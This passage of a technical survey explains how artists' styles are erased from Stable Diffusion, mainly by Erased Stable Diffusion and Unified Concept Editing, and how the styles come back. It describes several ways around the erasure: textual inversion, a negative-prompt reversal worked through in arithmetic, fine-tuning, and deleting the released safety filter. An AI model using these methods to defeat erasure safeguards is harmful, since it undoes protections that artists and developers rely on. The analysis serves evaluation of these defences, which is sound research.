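# Erasing artists' styles from image-generation models, and how the styles are recovered

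## How an image model responds to an artist's name, and what erasing it could mean

Text-to-image models produce pictures from written descriptions, called prompts, and can imitate artists named in them. Stable Diffusion, a family of models whose weights (the learned numbers that determine what a model draws) have been publicly downloadable since 2022, produces swirling brushstrokes when a prompt ends with "in the style of Van Gogh". It can also imitate many living illustrators when given their names. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) cites a count of more than 1,800 artistic styles that diffusion models can mimic. How closely a model imitates an artist depends on its training data. In *How Many Images Does It Take?* (2024), the imitation score is around 0.2 for artists with few training images and rises with the number of images. In January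 2023, the artist Sarah Andersen and others sued Stability AI, a company behind Stable Diffusion.

Concept erasure means changing a trained model so that it stops producing a chosen concept, here one artist's style. The edited model is the erased model, and the model before the edit is the original model. Researchers published the first methods in 2023, and within months other researchers had recovered the styles. Both groups work on how a name in the prompt affects the look of the finished picture, so this section explains that first.

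### From noise to a picture

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this design to reduce the computation needed for image generation. Earlier diffusion models worked directly on pixels, and training the most powerful ones often took hundreds of GPU-days. Rombach and colleagues first trained an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress and restore images. The encoder $\mathcal{E}$ turns an image $x$ into a much smaller grid of numbers, the latent $z=\mathcal{E}(x)$, and the decoder $\mathcal{D}$ turns the latent back into something very close to $x$. The diffusion model then works only on latents.

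A second network does that work. During training, a program takes the latent of a captioned picture, picks a time step $t$ at random, and mixes in the amount of random noise $\epsilon$ that belongs to that step, which gives a noisy latent $z_t$. The network, a so-called U-Net, receives $z_t$, the time step and the caption in numerical form, $c$, and outputs an estimate of the noise. Training adjusts its weights $\theta$ to shrink the squared error:

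$$L=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

Generation runs in the opposite direction, starting from a latent $z_T$ of pure noise. The network estimates the noise in it, and the program subtracts part of that estimate to get $z_{T-1}$. The program repeats this, often for about 50 steps, until it reaches $z_0$, which the decoder converts into an image. Because the network uses $c$ in every estimate, an artist's name in the prompt affects the image at each step.

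### How the name gets in

The text encoder produces $c$. It splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each token in a table. These vectors are the word embeddings. Further layers add information to each vector from its neighbours, and the output is the text embedding. According to *Investigating Prompt Engineering in Diffusion Models* (2022), the encoder in Stable Diffusion outputs 768 numbers for each of 77 token positions, including padding. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) gives about 123 million parameters for the text encoder and 860 million for the larger U-Net.

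The text embedding influences the image through cross-attention layers inside the U-Net. Each such layer computes

$$Q=W_Q\,\varphi(z_t),\qquad K=W_K\,c,\qquad V=W_V\,c,$$

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,$$

where $\varphi(z_t)$ stands for the image features at that layer and $d$ is a scaling constant, the length of the vectors. Every location in the image supplies a query, a row of $Q$. Every token supplies a key and a value. The product of a query and a key gives a score for how relevant that token is to that location, and the softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one. The layer's output at the location is the weighted average of the values. Roughly speaking, keys settle where in the picture a word acts and values settle what it contributes.

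Only two matrices in the cross-attention layer, $W_K$ and $W_V$, act directly on the text, so someone can cut the link between a name and a style without changing most of the network. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) calls the cross-attention parameters a "gateway to the prompt". It compares two similar pictures of a car, one from a prompt that included the word "car" and one from a prompt that didn't. The contribution of cross-attention depended on the word, while self-attention, which relates parts of the image to one another, contributed to the car's features in both cases. An edit that stops cross-attention from responding to an artist's name may therefore leave the ability to produce that artist's style largely intact in the other layers.

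### Turning up the prompt

Image generators usually strengthen the prompt with classifier-free guidance. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained a single network both with and without a condition, by replacing the condition with an empty token at random during training. At generation time the program runs the network both ways and combines the two predictions:

$$\tilde{\epsilon}=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)+\alpha\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)\right]$$

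The term $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)$ is the noise estimate without a prompt, and $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)$ is the estimate with one. The bracket contains the difference between them, which the guidance scale $\alpha$ multiplies. According to *Understanding Diffusion Models* (2022), the prompt has no effect when $\alpha$ is 0, and the result is the estimate with the prompt when $\alpha$ is 1. Above 1, the picture moves towards the prompt and away from what the model would draw without one. Ho and Salimans wrote the formula as $(1+w)$ times the estimate with the prompt minus $w$ times the estimate without it, which is equivalent when $\alpha=1+w$. A high $\alpha$ makes the samples less varied.

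When the prompt is just an artist's name, the bracketed difference is the closest thing the model has to a numerical description of the style. In *Erasing Concepts*, Gandikota and colleagues amplified this difference tenfold, ran it through the decoder and found recognisable patterns of the style in the resulting image. Their erasure method, Erased Stable Diffusion, fine-tunes the model to steer away from a name by subtracting this difference where ordinary guidance would add it.

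### Why developers edit a finished model

Before editing a model's weights to stop it from producing certain images, developers tried simpler methods. The first public version of Stable Diffusion came with a filter that blanked out explicit images. Because the code was public, users could delete the filter, and Gandikota and colleagues cite an August 2022 tutorial titled "How to remove the safety filter in 5 seconds". Users can also disable methods that steer each picture away from a concept while the model generates it. *OPSD-Erase* (2026) states that when a model has open weights, meaning parameters that anyone may download, run and change, a person who runs it on their own machine can leave out every component outside the weights.

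The thorough alternative is to remove the unwanted pictures from the training data and retrain the model from scratch. Gandikota and colleagues give a figure of 150,000 GPU-hours for doing this with Stable Diffusion 2.0, where the target was explicit images. They cite the model card of an earlier release, version 1.4, so the figure is safer to use as an order of magnitude than as an exact amount. To remove a style, a developer can delete the pictures that carry the artist's name, but Gandikota and colleagues note that a model may have learned the style from a large and unknown part of its data.

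Editing the weights avoids both problems, because the edit takes little computation and is saved in the model file itself. Gandikota and colleagues also claimed in 2023 that users could not get around their edit even with access to the weights, which would make an erased model safe to publish. Most later research tests that claim, directly or indirectly.

### Ordinary tools for teaching a model a style

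When erasure methods appeared, hobbyists and researchers could already teach a model something new from a handful of pictures with little computing power. Nobody designed these techniques as attacks, but attacks on erased models reuse them almost unchanged.

Textual inversion, from Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, adds a word to the vocabulary. The user picks a placeholder, $S_*$, and gives it a vector $v$ in the table of word embeddings. Everything else stays frozen. An optimiser then adjusts $v$ until prompts that contain the placeholder lead the model to reconstruct three to five sample pictures:

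$$v_*=\arg\min_{v}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_v,t)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

Here $c_v$ is the text embedding of a prompt with $v$ in the placeholder's position. The loss is the same as in ordinary training, but training updates only $v$. Gal and colleagues used 5,000 steps, which took about two hours on two GPUs. For styles, they trained on prompts of the form "A painting in the style of $S_*$" and showed results from the work of two illustrators. They also warned that someone could use the technique to copy an artist's style without paying the artist.

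DreamBooth (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022), built for pets and household objects, changes the model's weights. The user pairs three to five photographs with a prompt such as "a [V] dog", where [V] is a rare token with little prior meaning, and fine-tunes all layers of the model on them. A second term in the loss trains the model on images of dogs that it generated before the fine-tuning, so that the word "dog" does not come to mean this one animal. Training takes about 1,000 steps, or five minutes on a single A100 GPU. When people compared the two tools, 68% of answers favoured DreamBooth for likeness to the subject and 22% favoured textual inversion. Ruiz and colleagues write that this is to be expected, because a learned word can only call up what the frozen model can already express, while fine-tuning can add something new to the model.

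LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, makes fine-tuning lighter. *LoRA* (2021) introduced it for language models, and it works for image models as well. The original weight matrix $W_0$ stays fixed and training produces an addition to it,

$$W=W_0+BA,$$

where $B$ is tall and thin and $A$ is short and wide. If $W_0$ has $n_{\text{out}}$ rows and $n_{\text{in}}$ columns, an addition of rank $r$ needs only $r(n_{\text{in}}+n_{\text{out}})$ numbers. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses a rank of 8 for matrices with sides of around 4,096. That comes to 65,536 numbers in place of 16.8 million, a 256th of the full matrix. The addition fits in a small separate file that its maker can share, and *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) points to the growing stock of ready-made ones on Civitai and Hugging Face, two sites that host models. For a user who finds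 the right file there, no training is necessary at all.

### Three things "erased" could mean

A developer who says that a style has been erased may mean only that the artist's name no longer produces it. The prompt "a village in the style of Thomas Kinkade" then gives a village in some other style. A stronger claim is that no input can bring the style back, including odd strings of tokens and vectors that don't correspond to any word. An even stronger claim is that the model's weights no longer contain the ability to produce the style.

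A coherent picture without the artist's style doesn't show that a model has lost the style, because the model may merely fail to connect it with the artist's name. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, illustrate this with the nonsense prompt "asdf hjasfk", for which a diffusion model still produces a coherent picture. They call the failure to connect name and style guidance-based avoidance and contrast it with destruction-based removal, where the edit makes the model less likely to produce the concept under any prompt. Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, had earlier suspected something similar, that erasure methods amount to a filter on the input.

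Which claim a developer needs depends on what users can do with the model.

| What the user can do | What "erased" has to mean |
|---|---|
| Type text | The name, and other wording for the style, no longer works |
| Supply embeddings | No input brings the style back |
| Change the weights | The weights no longer hold the ability, and it does not come back easily |

People who use a model through a website can only type prompts. Even this case doesn't fit the modest claim perfectly, because a prompt can contain strange tokens that someone else found by optimisation on a copy of the weights. *OPSD-Erase* describes an intermediate case, where the attacker runs the published model on their own computer without any filter but still only types prompts. The paper excludes fine-tuning on the ground that retraining can in principle reintroduce any concept.

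Pham and colleagues assumed a more capable attacker, who holds the weights, knows the erasure method, has a few example images from a search engine and a fair amount of computing power, and may feed any vector into the model. The attacker may not change the weights, because Pham and colleagues regarded fine-tuning as a "trivial" way to undo an erasure. This restriction also makes the experiment cleaner, because if a frozen model produces the erased style after textual inversion, the U-Net did not need any further training to do so.

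Even so, textual inversion might assemble a style from a model's general abilities, even if the artist's work was never in the training data. Gal and colleagues presented the tool as a way to capture an "unknown" style. To test this possibility, Pham and colleagues compared concepts that are well represented in Stable Diffusion's training data with concepts that are probably absent from it. They also trained two small models on handwritten digits, one on all ten digits and the other on only nine. Textual inversion worked much worse for concepts missing from the training data, so a successful recovery is good evidence that something survived the edit. The evidence is weaker for styles than for digits, because painters' styles overlap more than digits do.

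Anyone who downloads open weights can change them. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) looks at users who fine-tune an erased model for an unrelated purpose and may undo the erasure by accident. It uses the term "erasure persistence" for an edit that survives this fine-tuning. *Concept Score Relearning* (2026) considers a deliberate attacker, who needs the erased weights, the original model, the artist's name and some computing power. The attacker doesn't need any pictures by the artist, because the original model can generate images in the style. Since the original model can already produce the style, this attack is more useful for testing the edit than it is concerning as a threat.

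Tests with fine-tuning are the hardest to interpret. DreamBooth can add a particular dog that was not in a model's training data, so a style that appears after fine-tuning may also be new. It would be evidence that the style survived erasure if the erased model needed fewer steps or fewer pictures to produce it than a model that never had the style.

Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, sort attacks by whether they require access to the diffusion model's internals, and remark that such access is rare in the real world. That is true of models offered only through a website, but people who use open-weight models normally have this access.

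### Measuring whether a style is there

All of these tests depend on a person or program judging whether an image is in the artist's style. That judgement is less reliable than the percentages suggest.

The most direct way to measure imitation is to ask people. In *Erasing Concepts*, Gandikota and colleagues showed 13 participants five real works by an artist and one further image, and asked how confident they were, from 1 to 5, that the same artist had made it. Genuine works averaged only 3.85, so the practical maximum is well below 5. Imitations from the original model averaged 3.21, and works by a different but similar human artist averaged 3.16. A rating near 3 therefore cannot distinguish an imitation from the work of a similar artist. Pham and colleagues collected 96 responses from each of 50 participants, but asked whether the image had the same style rather than whether the same artist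 had made it.

Studies that need thousands of judgements use a classifier. For *To Generate or Not?* (2023), Zhang, Jia and colleagues fine-tuned an image-recognition network on WikiArt, a large collection of paintings, to sort images into 129 style classes. They report an attack success rate, the share of images that the classifier assigns to the erased artist. The top-1 rate counts an image only if the classifier ranks that artist first, while the top-3 rate accepts any of the first three places. They added the top-3 rate because they found that the classifier sometimes didn't rank Van Gogh first for images that were evidently in his style. With 50 ordinary Van Gogh prompts and no attack, Erased Stable Diffusion scored 2% by top-1 and 16% by top-3. The top-3 rate can also count an image that only resembles the work of a painter with a similar style. The classifier has no label for anyone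 outside its 129 classes, which limits its use for less famous artists.

Three automatic scores appear in nearly every paper. One is the CLIP score, which uses a model that places images and texts in a common space to measure how close an image is to a phrase such as the artist's name. *EGLOCE* (2026) points out that CLIP captures what a picture is about but largely misses local texture such as brushstrokes, so the score can fall while the picture looks the same to a person. *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification* (2026) computes the score separately for prompts that describe only the style and prompts that describe only the content. This helps show whether the style or the content has changed, but the score still largely misses local texture.

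LPIPS measures the perceptual distance between two images, usually the outputs of the original and the erased model for the same prompt and starting noise. A high value suggests strong suppression on prompts that name the erased artist, but on other prompts it indicates collateral damage, which is unwanted change to other styles or subjects. LPIPS measures how much an image changed without identifying what changed, so it rises if a village turns into a harbour, even when the brushwork stays the same.

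FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares the statistics of a large batch of generated images with those of real photographs. It measures general image quality and is nearly useless for a single artist. In the tests for *Unified Concept Editing*, Gandikota and colleagues erased 50 artists at once and tested the model on captions of everyday photographs. FID rose only from 14.49 to 15.10, and the CLIP score fell only from 31.32 to 31.22. But the pictures had plainly changed, since LPIPS was 0.22, compared with 0.05 after erasing a single artist.

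*Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models* (2024) addresses the confusion of style with subject matter. Standard methods train an image descriptor on altered copies of a picture that keep its content but vary its style, so the descriptor learns to ignore style. The paper uses only alterations that preserve style, such as flips and rotations, to train a descriptor meant to respond to style and ignore subject matter.

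More recent studies often use a general-purpose AI model to judge whether an image matches an artist's style. *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates* (2026) uses GPT-4o-mini to answer yes or no to whether an image matches the style of one of five famous painters. The model is instructed to answer no when uncertain, so on prompts for an erased artist, every doubtful case counts as a successful erasure. It is unclear how well such judges agree with people. *StyleJudge* (2026) compared automatic and human ratings of 878 pairs of images from style transfer, a related task. Without special training, the model behind its judge showed almost no correlation with the human ratings (0.019). After training, and with differences between styles removed, the correlation on familiar styles reached 0.368. Only one person rated each pair, so the study could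 not measure how closely human raters agree with each other.

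## Erased Stable Diffusion: fine-tuning the model to steer away from a name

Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD, was one of the first methods for removing a style from the weights of a trained model. Gandikota and colleagues released it in March 2023 and presented it at a computer vision conference that October. To erase an artist's style, a developer gives the program the artist's name and a copy of the model. The program needs no pictures by the artist because the original model can already produce the style and provides the training material.

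### From a probability to a training target

The derivation begins with how likely each image should be after the edit. Write $\theta^*$ for the weights of the original model and $\theta$ for those of the erased model. $P_{\theta^*}(x)$ is the probability that the original model draws the image $x$, and $P_{\theta^*}(c\mid x)$ is the probability that the concept $c$, say "Van Gogh", describes that image. The erased model should draw images with probability

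$$P_\theta(x)\propto\frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c\mid x)^{\eta}}.$$

The better the name fits an image, the rarer the division makes that image. Suppose the original model is equally likely to draw two images, and "Van Gogh" describes the first with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.1. The erased model should draw the second image eight times as often as the first if $\eta$ is 1, and 64 times as often if $\eta$ is 2. The developer chooses $\eta$, which sets the strength of the erasure.

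A diffusion model doesn't output the probability $P(c\mid x)$, but Bayes' rule expresses it through quantities that the model can handle:

$$P(c\mid x)=\frac{P(x\mid c)\,P(c)}{P(x)}.$$

Substituting this and taking logarithms gives

$$\log P_\theta(x)=\log P_{\theta^*}(x)-\eta\left[\log P_{\theta^*}(x\mid c)-\log P_{\theta^*}(x)\right]+\text{constant}.$$

The constant absorbs $P(c)$, which is the same for every image. It disappears in the next step, which takes the gradient with respect to $x$, the direction in which a small change to the image raises its probability fastest:

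$$\nabla\log P_\theta(x)=\nabla\log P_{\theta^*}(x)-\eta\left[\nabla\log P_{\theta^*}(x\mid c)-\nabla\log P_{\theta^*}(x)\right].$$

Diffusion models do supply these gradients. At any given time step, the noise estimate is the gradient for the noisy image multiplied by a negative factor, and the factor is the same for every term. Noise estimates can therefore take the place of the gradients, which yields the training target:

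$$\epsilon_{\text{target}}=\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t)-\eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t)\right].$$

The target is the prediction without a prompt, minus $\eta$ times the change that the name makes to that prediction. Classifier-free guidance adds this change instead of subtracting it.

Researchers had subtracted concepts in this way before. *Compositional Visual Generation and Inference with Energy Based Models* (2020) combined concepts by arithmetic on model outputs and found that a negation needs another concept or distribution to start from. Without one, the model produced chaotic textures that lacked the unwanted concept but were useless. ESD starts from the model's prediction without a prompt. *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models* (2022) applied negation to diffusion models while they generated a picture. ESD's new step was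 to use the subtraction as a training target, so that its effect is stored in the weights.

The derivation is approximate. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains that guided models do not sample from the distribution that the guidance formula suggests. The formula combines predictions separately at each noise level, and combining two noisy distributions gives a different result from combining the clean ones and then adding noise. ESD's target has the form of guidance with a scale of $-\eta$, so even a perfectly trained model wouldn't generate images with exactly the probabilities in the first formula.

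Another gap between the derivation and the method matters more for artists' styles. Tuan Anh Bui, who also works on concept erasure, describes it in notes on the paper by Gandikota and colleagues. The first formula is about $P_\theta(x)$, the images that the erased model generates without a prompt. Following it literally would mean retraining the prediction without a prompt, $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)$, but ESD retrains the prediction for the name, $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)$. The training therefore produces a model that avoids Van Gogh's style only when the prompt contains "Van Gogh", whereas the derivation describes a model that avoids the style in general.

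### The training loop

Training uses two copies of the U-Net that both start with the original weights. One copy stays frozen and the other changes. Each step runs as follows:

1. The program picks a random time step $t$. Starting from pure noise, the trainable copy generates a picture from the artist's name and stops at step $t$, which leaves a half-finished latent $z_t$.
2. The frozen copy estimates the noise in $z_t$ twice, once with the name and once without a prompt.
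3. The program combines the two estimates into the target.
4. The trainable copy estimates the noise in $z_t$ with the name, and the optimiser adjusts its weights to bring this estimate closer to the target.

The loss is again a squared error:

$$L_{\text{ESD}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_{\text{target}}\rVert_2^2\right].$$

Gandikota and colleagues ran 1,000 such steps on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with one latent per step and a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. For styles they set $\eta$ to 1 and used only the artist's name as the prompt.

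The copy being fine-tuned generates the partly denoised images used in training. These images probably contain less and less of the style as training proceeds, so later training steps include few latents in which the style is already strong. The loss also has no term for other artists or for the empty prompt, so any change in the model's predictions for them is a side effect.

### What the name does after the edit

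Suppose the original model predicts 0.2 for one number in the latent grid without a prompt, and 0.7 with the artist's name. The name raises the prediction by 0.5, so with $\eta=1$ the target is $0.2-0.5=-0.3$.

Image generators then apply guidance, often with a scale of about 7.5. If the prediction without a prompt is still 0.2 after the edit, the results are:

| Model | Prediction with the name | Result at guidance 7.5 |
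|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.7 | 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.5 = 3.95 |
| Erased with ESD | −0.3 | 0.2 − 7.5 × 0.5 = −3.55 |
| Trained to ignore the name | 0.2 | 0.2 + 7.5 × 0 = 0.2 |

The name now steers the picture away from the style, and guidance amplifies this effect as strongly as it used to amplify the imitation. For this one step, the erased model acts like the original model with a guidance scale of −7.5. Later steps are harder to compare because the two models are soon processing different pictures.

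The assumption about the prediction without a prompt may not hold exactly. In Stable Diffusion, the empty prompt also has a text embedding, which passes through the same cross-attention layers as any other. Training those layers on an artist's name can therefore shift the prediction for the empty prompt.

The last row of the table corresponds to the method in *Towards Safe Self-Distillation of Internet-Scale Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, by Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023). They train the prediction for the name to match the prediction without a prompt, so that the name has no effect at any guidance scale. The arithmetic supports their objection that ESD depends heavily on guidance, since the ESD model gives −0.3 at a scale of 1 and −3.55 at 7.5. They also expect problems when a developer subtracts several concepts at once, because the differences may partly cancel.

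Steering a model away from a style doesn't specify what it should produce instead. *All but One* (2023) reports that after ESD, prompts containing the erased name tend to produce completely unrelated content. An artist's name can also affect more than style. When Kim and colleagues trained their own model to ignore Van Gogh, the prompt "Sunflowers by Vincent van Gogh" began to produce photorealistic flowers, presumably because the name had also cued the model to produce a painting. They got paintings back by using a slowly updated average of the weights.

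The arithmetic also suggests a way to reverse the edit. Stable Diffusion lets users enter a negative prompt, which replaces the empty prompt in the guidance formula. If a user of the erased model enters the artist's name there, along with an ordinary prompt whose prediction is 0.2, the result is $-0.3+7.5\times(0.2+0.3)=3.45$, close to the 3.95 of the original imitation. A real network may not follow the arithmetic this closely, since training covered only pictures that the model generated from the name.

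### Which weights to train

Gandikota and colleagues offer two main versions of the method. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the image, while ESD-u trains only the other layers of the U-Net.

ESD-u was too imprecise for erasing styles. When the target was Van Gogh, it also removed aspects of his style from pictures in the styles of other artists. The layers it trains have no direct access to the text and work on the picture whatever the prompt. The model presumably uses many of the same features to draw thick strokes or strong colours for Van Gogh and for other painters. Training can reduce the loss in these layers only by changing how the model draws those features, which affects every prompt. Gandikota and colleagues recommend ESD-u for explicit images, which can appear even when the prompt doesn't mention them.

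ESD-x's effect can depend on whether the prompt names the artist. It removed Van Gogh's style when the prompt named him and changed other styles much less. Gandikota and colleagues add on their project page that a narrow edit is useful because some artists may want their style erased while others want theirs kept.

Using ESD-x also ties the erasure to the artist's name. It changes only the cross-attention weights, so if another text embedding makes the edited layers output the right values, the rest of the network can still draw the style.

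Gandikota and colleagues used an object, the Eiffel Tower, to test how far the edit reaches beyond the exact words erased. They used ESD-x to erase five paraphrases of the tower's name, among them "Parisian Iron Lady" and "A famous landmark of Paris", then generated 100 images from prompts that named the tower directly. The original model drew the tower in 79 images, and the erased models drew it in 38 on average. The researchers conclude that the method responds to meaning and does not overfit to particular words, and they report similar results when they erased the name and prompted with paraphrases. The edit does spread to related wording, but the tower still appeared nearly half as often as before. The experiment did not test paraphrases of an artist's name, which might be a description of the technique or the title of a famous painting.

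LPIPS gives a rough idea of how narrow the edit is. Gandikota and colleagues erased ten artists or art topics one at a time and compared pictures from before and after. Pictures in the erased style changed by 0.31 to 0.47, and pictures in other styles by 0.15 to 0.26. For Van Gogh the values were 0.35 and 0.23, so pictures in other styles changed about two thirds as much as the Van Gogh pictures. A change of 0.23 is visible, whether in style or only in layout, though Gandikota and colleagues call the interference with other styles minimal.

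The researchers also tried to erase a single painting, *The Starry Night*. They added noise to the painting itself instead of having the model generate the training pictures. The erased model no longer reproduced *The Starry Night*, but its imitation of Van Gogh's general style was almost unchanged.

### The user study

The main evidence that ESD removes styles is a user study of four artists (Kelly McKernan, Thomas Kinkade, Tyler Edlin and Kilian Eng) and one art topic, the series *Ajin: Demi-Human*. Users had reported that Stable Diffusion imitated all five. The prompts were generic, such as "Art by [artist]" or "An image in the style of [artist]".

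Participants rated their confidence, from 1 to 5, that the artist had made a given image. Besides genuine works, works by similar artists (Nicky Boehme for Thomas Kinkade, for example) and the original model's imitations, they saw images from ESD-x and from two methods that leave the weights alone:

- Safe Latent Diffusion subtracts the unwanted concept from the guidance while the model generates the picture. Gandikota and colleagues replaced its usual list of unsafe concepts with the artist's name.
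- The negative-prompt method uses the artist's name as the negative prompt.

To measure whether erasing one artist's style also damaged others, the study included pictures in an artist's style from models trained to erase a different artist. The 13 participants gave about 170 responses each. The table shows mean ratings with 95% margins.

| Source of the image | This artist erased | Another artist erased |
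|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | 1.12 ± 0.06 | 2.92 ± 0.18 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 2.00 ± 0.14 | 2.50 ± 0.16 |
| Negative prompt | 2.22 ± 0.16 | 2.44 ± 0.15 |

For comparison, genuine works averaged 3.85, works by similar artists 3.16, and imitations by the original model 3.21.

ESD-x did best on both measures. Its mean of 1.12 is close to the bottom of the scale, so nearly every response must have been a 1. The guidance formula helps explain why the negative prompt did so much worse. If the prompt and the negative prompt are both just the artist's name, the difference between their predictions is zero. In the worked example the result is 0.7, the ordinary prediction with the name. Guidance no longer amplifies the style, but it doesn't remove it either. The prompts in the study contained a few words besides the name, so the predictions cancelled only approximately.

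Thirteen participants are enough to establish a drop from 3.21 to 1.12, because the gap is many times the margin of error and another thirteen people would very likely see it too. The study is much weaker evidence about particular artists or kinds of image. It collected about 2,200 responses across nine kinds of image and five artists, or roughly 50 for each combination, and the averages could hide an artist for whom the method worked badly. The margins of error are also too narrow if they treat every response as independent, because responses from the same person tend to be similar.

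The question participants answered also limits the result. Someone may doubt that Kinkade made a picture because his style is missing, but equally because the subject is strange or the quality is poor. Prompts like "Art by [artist]" don't specify a subject, so the erased model could draw almost anything. The study also included no works by dissimilar artists, so it doesn't show whether 1.12 is simply the rating that any unrelated picture would get.

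The figures for collateral damage are less clear than those for erasure. With ESD-x, ratings for pictures in the styles of artists who were not the target fell from 3.21 to 2.92. The two margins overlap only slightly, so some loss is likely. Gandikota and colleagues conclude from these ratings that the method "does not interfere with other artistic styles". The ratings don't support so strong a claim, although ESD-x clearly did less damage than the two alternatives.

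Every prompt for an erased style in the study contained the artist's name. The study is good evidence that the styles were erased in the narrow sense that the name no longer produces them. It did not test whether other inputs still do.

### Tests by other researchers

Later papers often use ESD as a baseline for their own methods, so their writers have some incentive to find weaknesses in it. Most of these papers report that ESD erases strongly but also damages things it wasn't meant to erase.

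*Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) generated 100 images for each style and found fairly strong erasure by CLIP score, but a significant loss of image quality. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues, 2026) erased Van Gogh and Kelly McKernan and used GPT-5 as one of the judges of style. It places ESD-x and ESD-u among the methods that remove too much and visibly degrade the whole picture. In *DuMo* (2025), Van Gogh pictures from the ESD model differed from the originals in structure as well as style, which the paper calls excessive erasure. Its LPIPS values for ESD-x after erasing Van Gogh were 0.40 for his pictures and 0.26 for others, close to those in the original ESD paper.

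One would expect a method that only pushes away from a style to change an image's structure. The difference between the predictions with and without "Van Gogh" probably includes his wheat fields and cypresses as well as his brushwork, and ESD subtracts all of it.

Unlike these papers, *ActErase* (2026) found that ESD can also erase too little. It used 50 prompts per artist and Zhang and colleagues' style classifier. The table shows how often the classifier still recognised the erased artist in pictures from the ESD model.

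| Erased artist | Top-1 | Top-3 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 36% | 68% | 78% |
| Picasso | 0% | 30% | 56% |
| Leonardo da Vinci | 0% | 0% | 2% |

Nobody attacked the model in this test. The top-1 and top-3 rates for Van Gogh are far above the 2% and 16% that Zhang and colleagues measured, also with 50 ordinary prompts, so the choice of prompts and the training details seem to matter a lot. The differences between artists are just as large. Van Gogh may be harder to erase because his pictures are so common in the training data, though the classifier may also tend to label any expressive painting as a Van Gogh. A developer can't assume that settings that erase one artist's style will erase another's.

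*ActErase* reports better general image quality for ESD than *Orthogonal Concept Erasure* does. On 30,000 everyday captions, the three ESD models had FID scores between 15.8 and 17.1, compared with 16.9 to 18.2 for a competing method, Concept-prune. ESD's damage may be concentrated in paintings, which everyday captions rarely describe.

### The claim of permanence

Gandikota and colleagues claimed that their method does more than stop the artist's name from working. According to the abstract, it removes concepts permanently, so it "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". The introduction describes the approach as "making it safe to distribute its weights", and the conclusion repeats this claim. Elsewhere the wording is more careful. One passage says only that users cannot easily circumvent the erasure, and the project page calls it "not easy to circumvent".

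The claim rests on a comparison with filters and Safe Latent Diffusion, which a user can disable by deleting a separate piece of code. ESD has no such code to delete, which is a real advantage, but this rules out only one way around the erasure. Some other input might still produce the style, or a little further training might restore it. The paper tests neither possibility. Its style experiments all use ordinary prompts, and the closest it comes to searching for other workarounds is its use of paraphrases for the Eiffel Tower.

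ESD-x also leaves most of the model's weights unchanged, which makes it an odd basis for a claim about what they contain. Gandikota and colleagues chose it for styles because its effect depends on the artist's name being in the prompt. ESD-u changes the layers that produce the image and might have supported a stronger claim, but it would also have damaged other artists' styles.

The limitations that Gandikota and colleagues did acknowledge concern the quality of the edit. For whole classes of objects and for some styles, they found a trade-off between erasing the target completely and preserving everything else. Erasing "church" sometimes removed the crosses and left the building. Erasing one artist occasionally affected another, as their conference poster shows with Rembrandt, Van Gogh and Picasso. A higher $\eta$ strengthens the erasure but also does more damage to other images. They measured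 this effect only for explicit images, where raising $\eta$ from 1 to 10 increased the share removed from 83% to 92% and the loss of accuracy on pictures of ordinary objects from 7% to 34%.

Gandikota and colleagues also made their claim easy to check by publishing the weights of six ESD-x models, one for Van Gogh and one for each of the five styles tested in the user study. By August 2023, two months before the conference, Pham and colleagues had used these weights to recover the erased styles by learning a new word for each one.

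## Unified Concept Editing: rewriting the attention weights by formula

Unified Concept Editing (UCE), a second 2023 method by Gandikota and colleagues, gives an artist's name the output of a replacement concept, such as "art". Erased Stable Diffusion, by contrast, steers a model away from the name without specifying what to draw instead. In UCE, the developer supplies only the names to erase, the replacement, and a list of names to preserve. A program then computes the new weights from a formula, without any training.

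UCE changes only the key and value matrices in the cross-attention layers. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 16 of these layers and therefore 32 matrices. *Empty Space* (Novello and Tonello, 2026) reports that the matrices total 19 million parameters in version 1.5, which has the same architecture. That is about 2% of the U-Net.

### A least-squares problem

Let $W_{\text{old}}$ be one of these matrices before the edit and $W$ the same matrix afterwards. $E$ is the set of artists to erase, with text embeddings $c_i$, and $P$ is the set to preserve, with text embeddings $c_j$. The replacement concept has the embedding $c_*$, so the desired output for an erased artist is $v_i^*=W_{\text{old}}c_*$. UCE chooses the matrix $W$ that minimises

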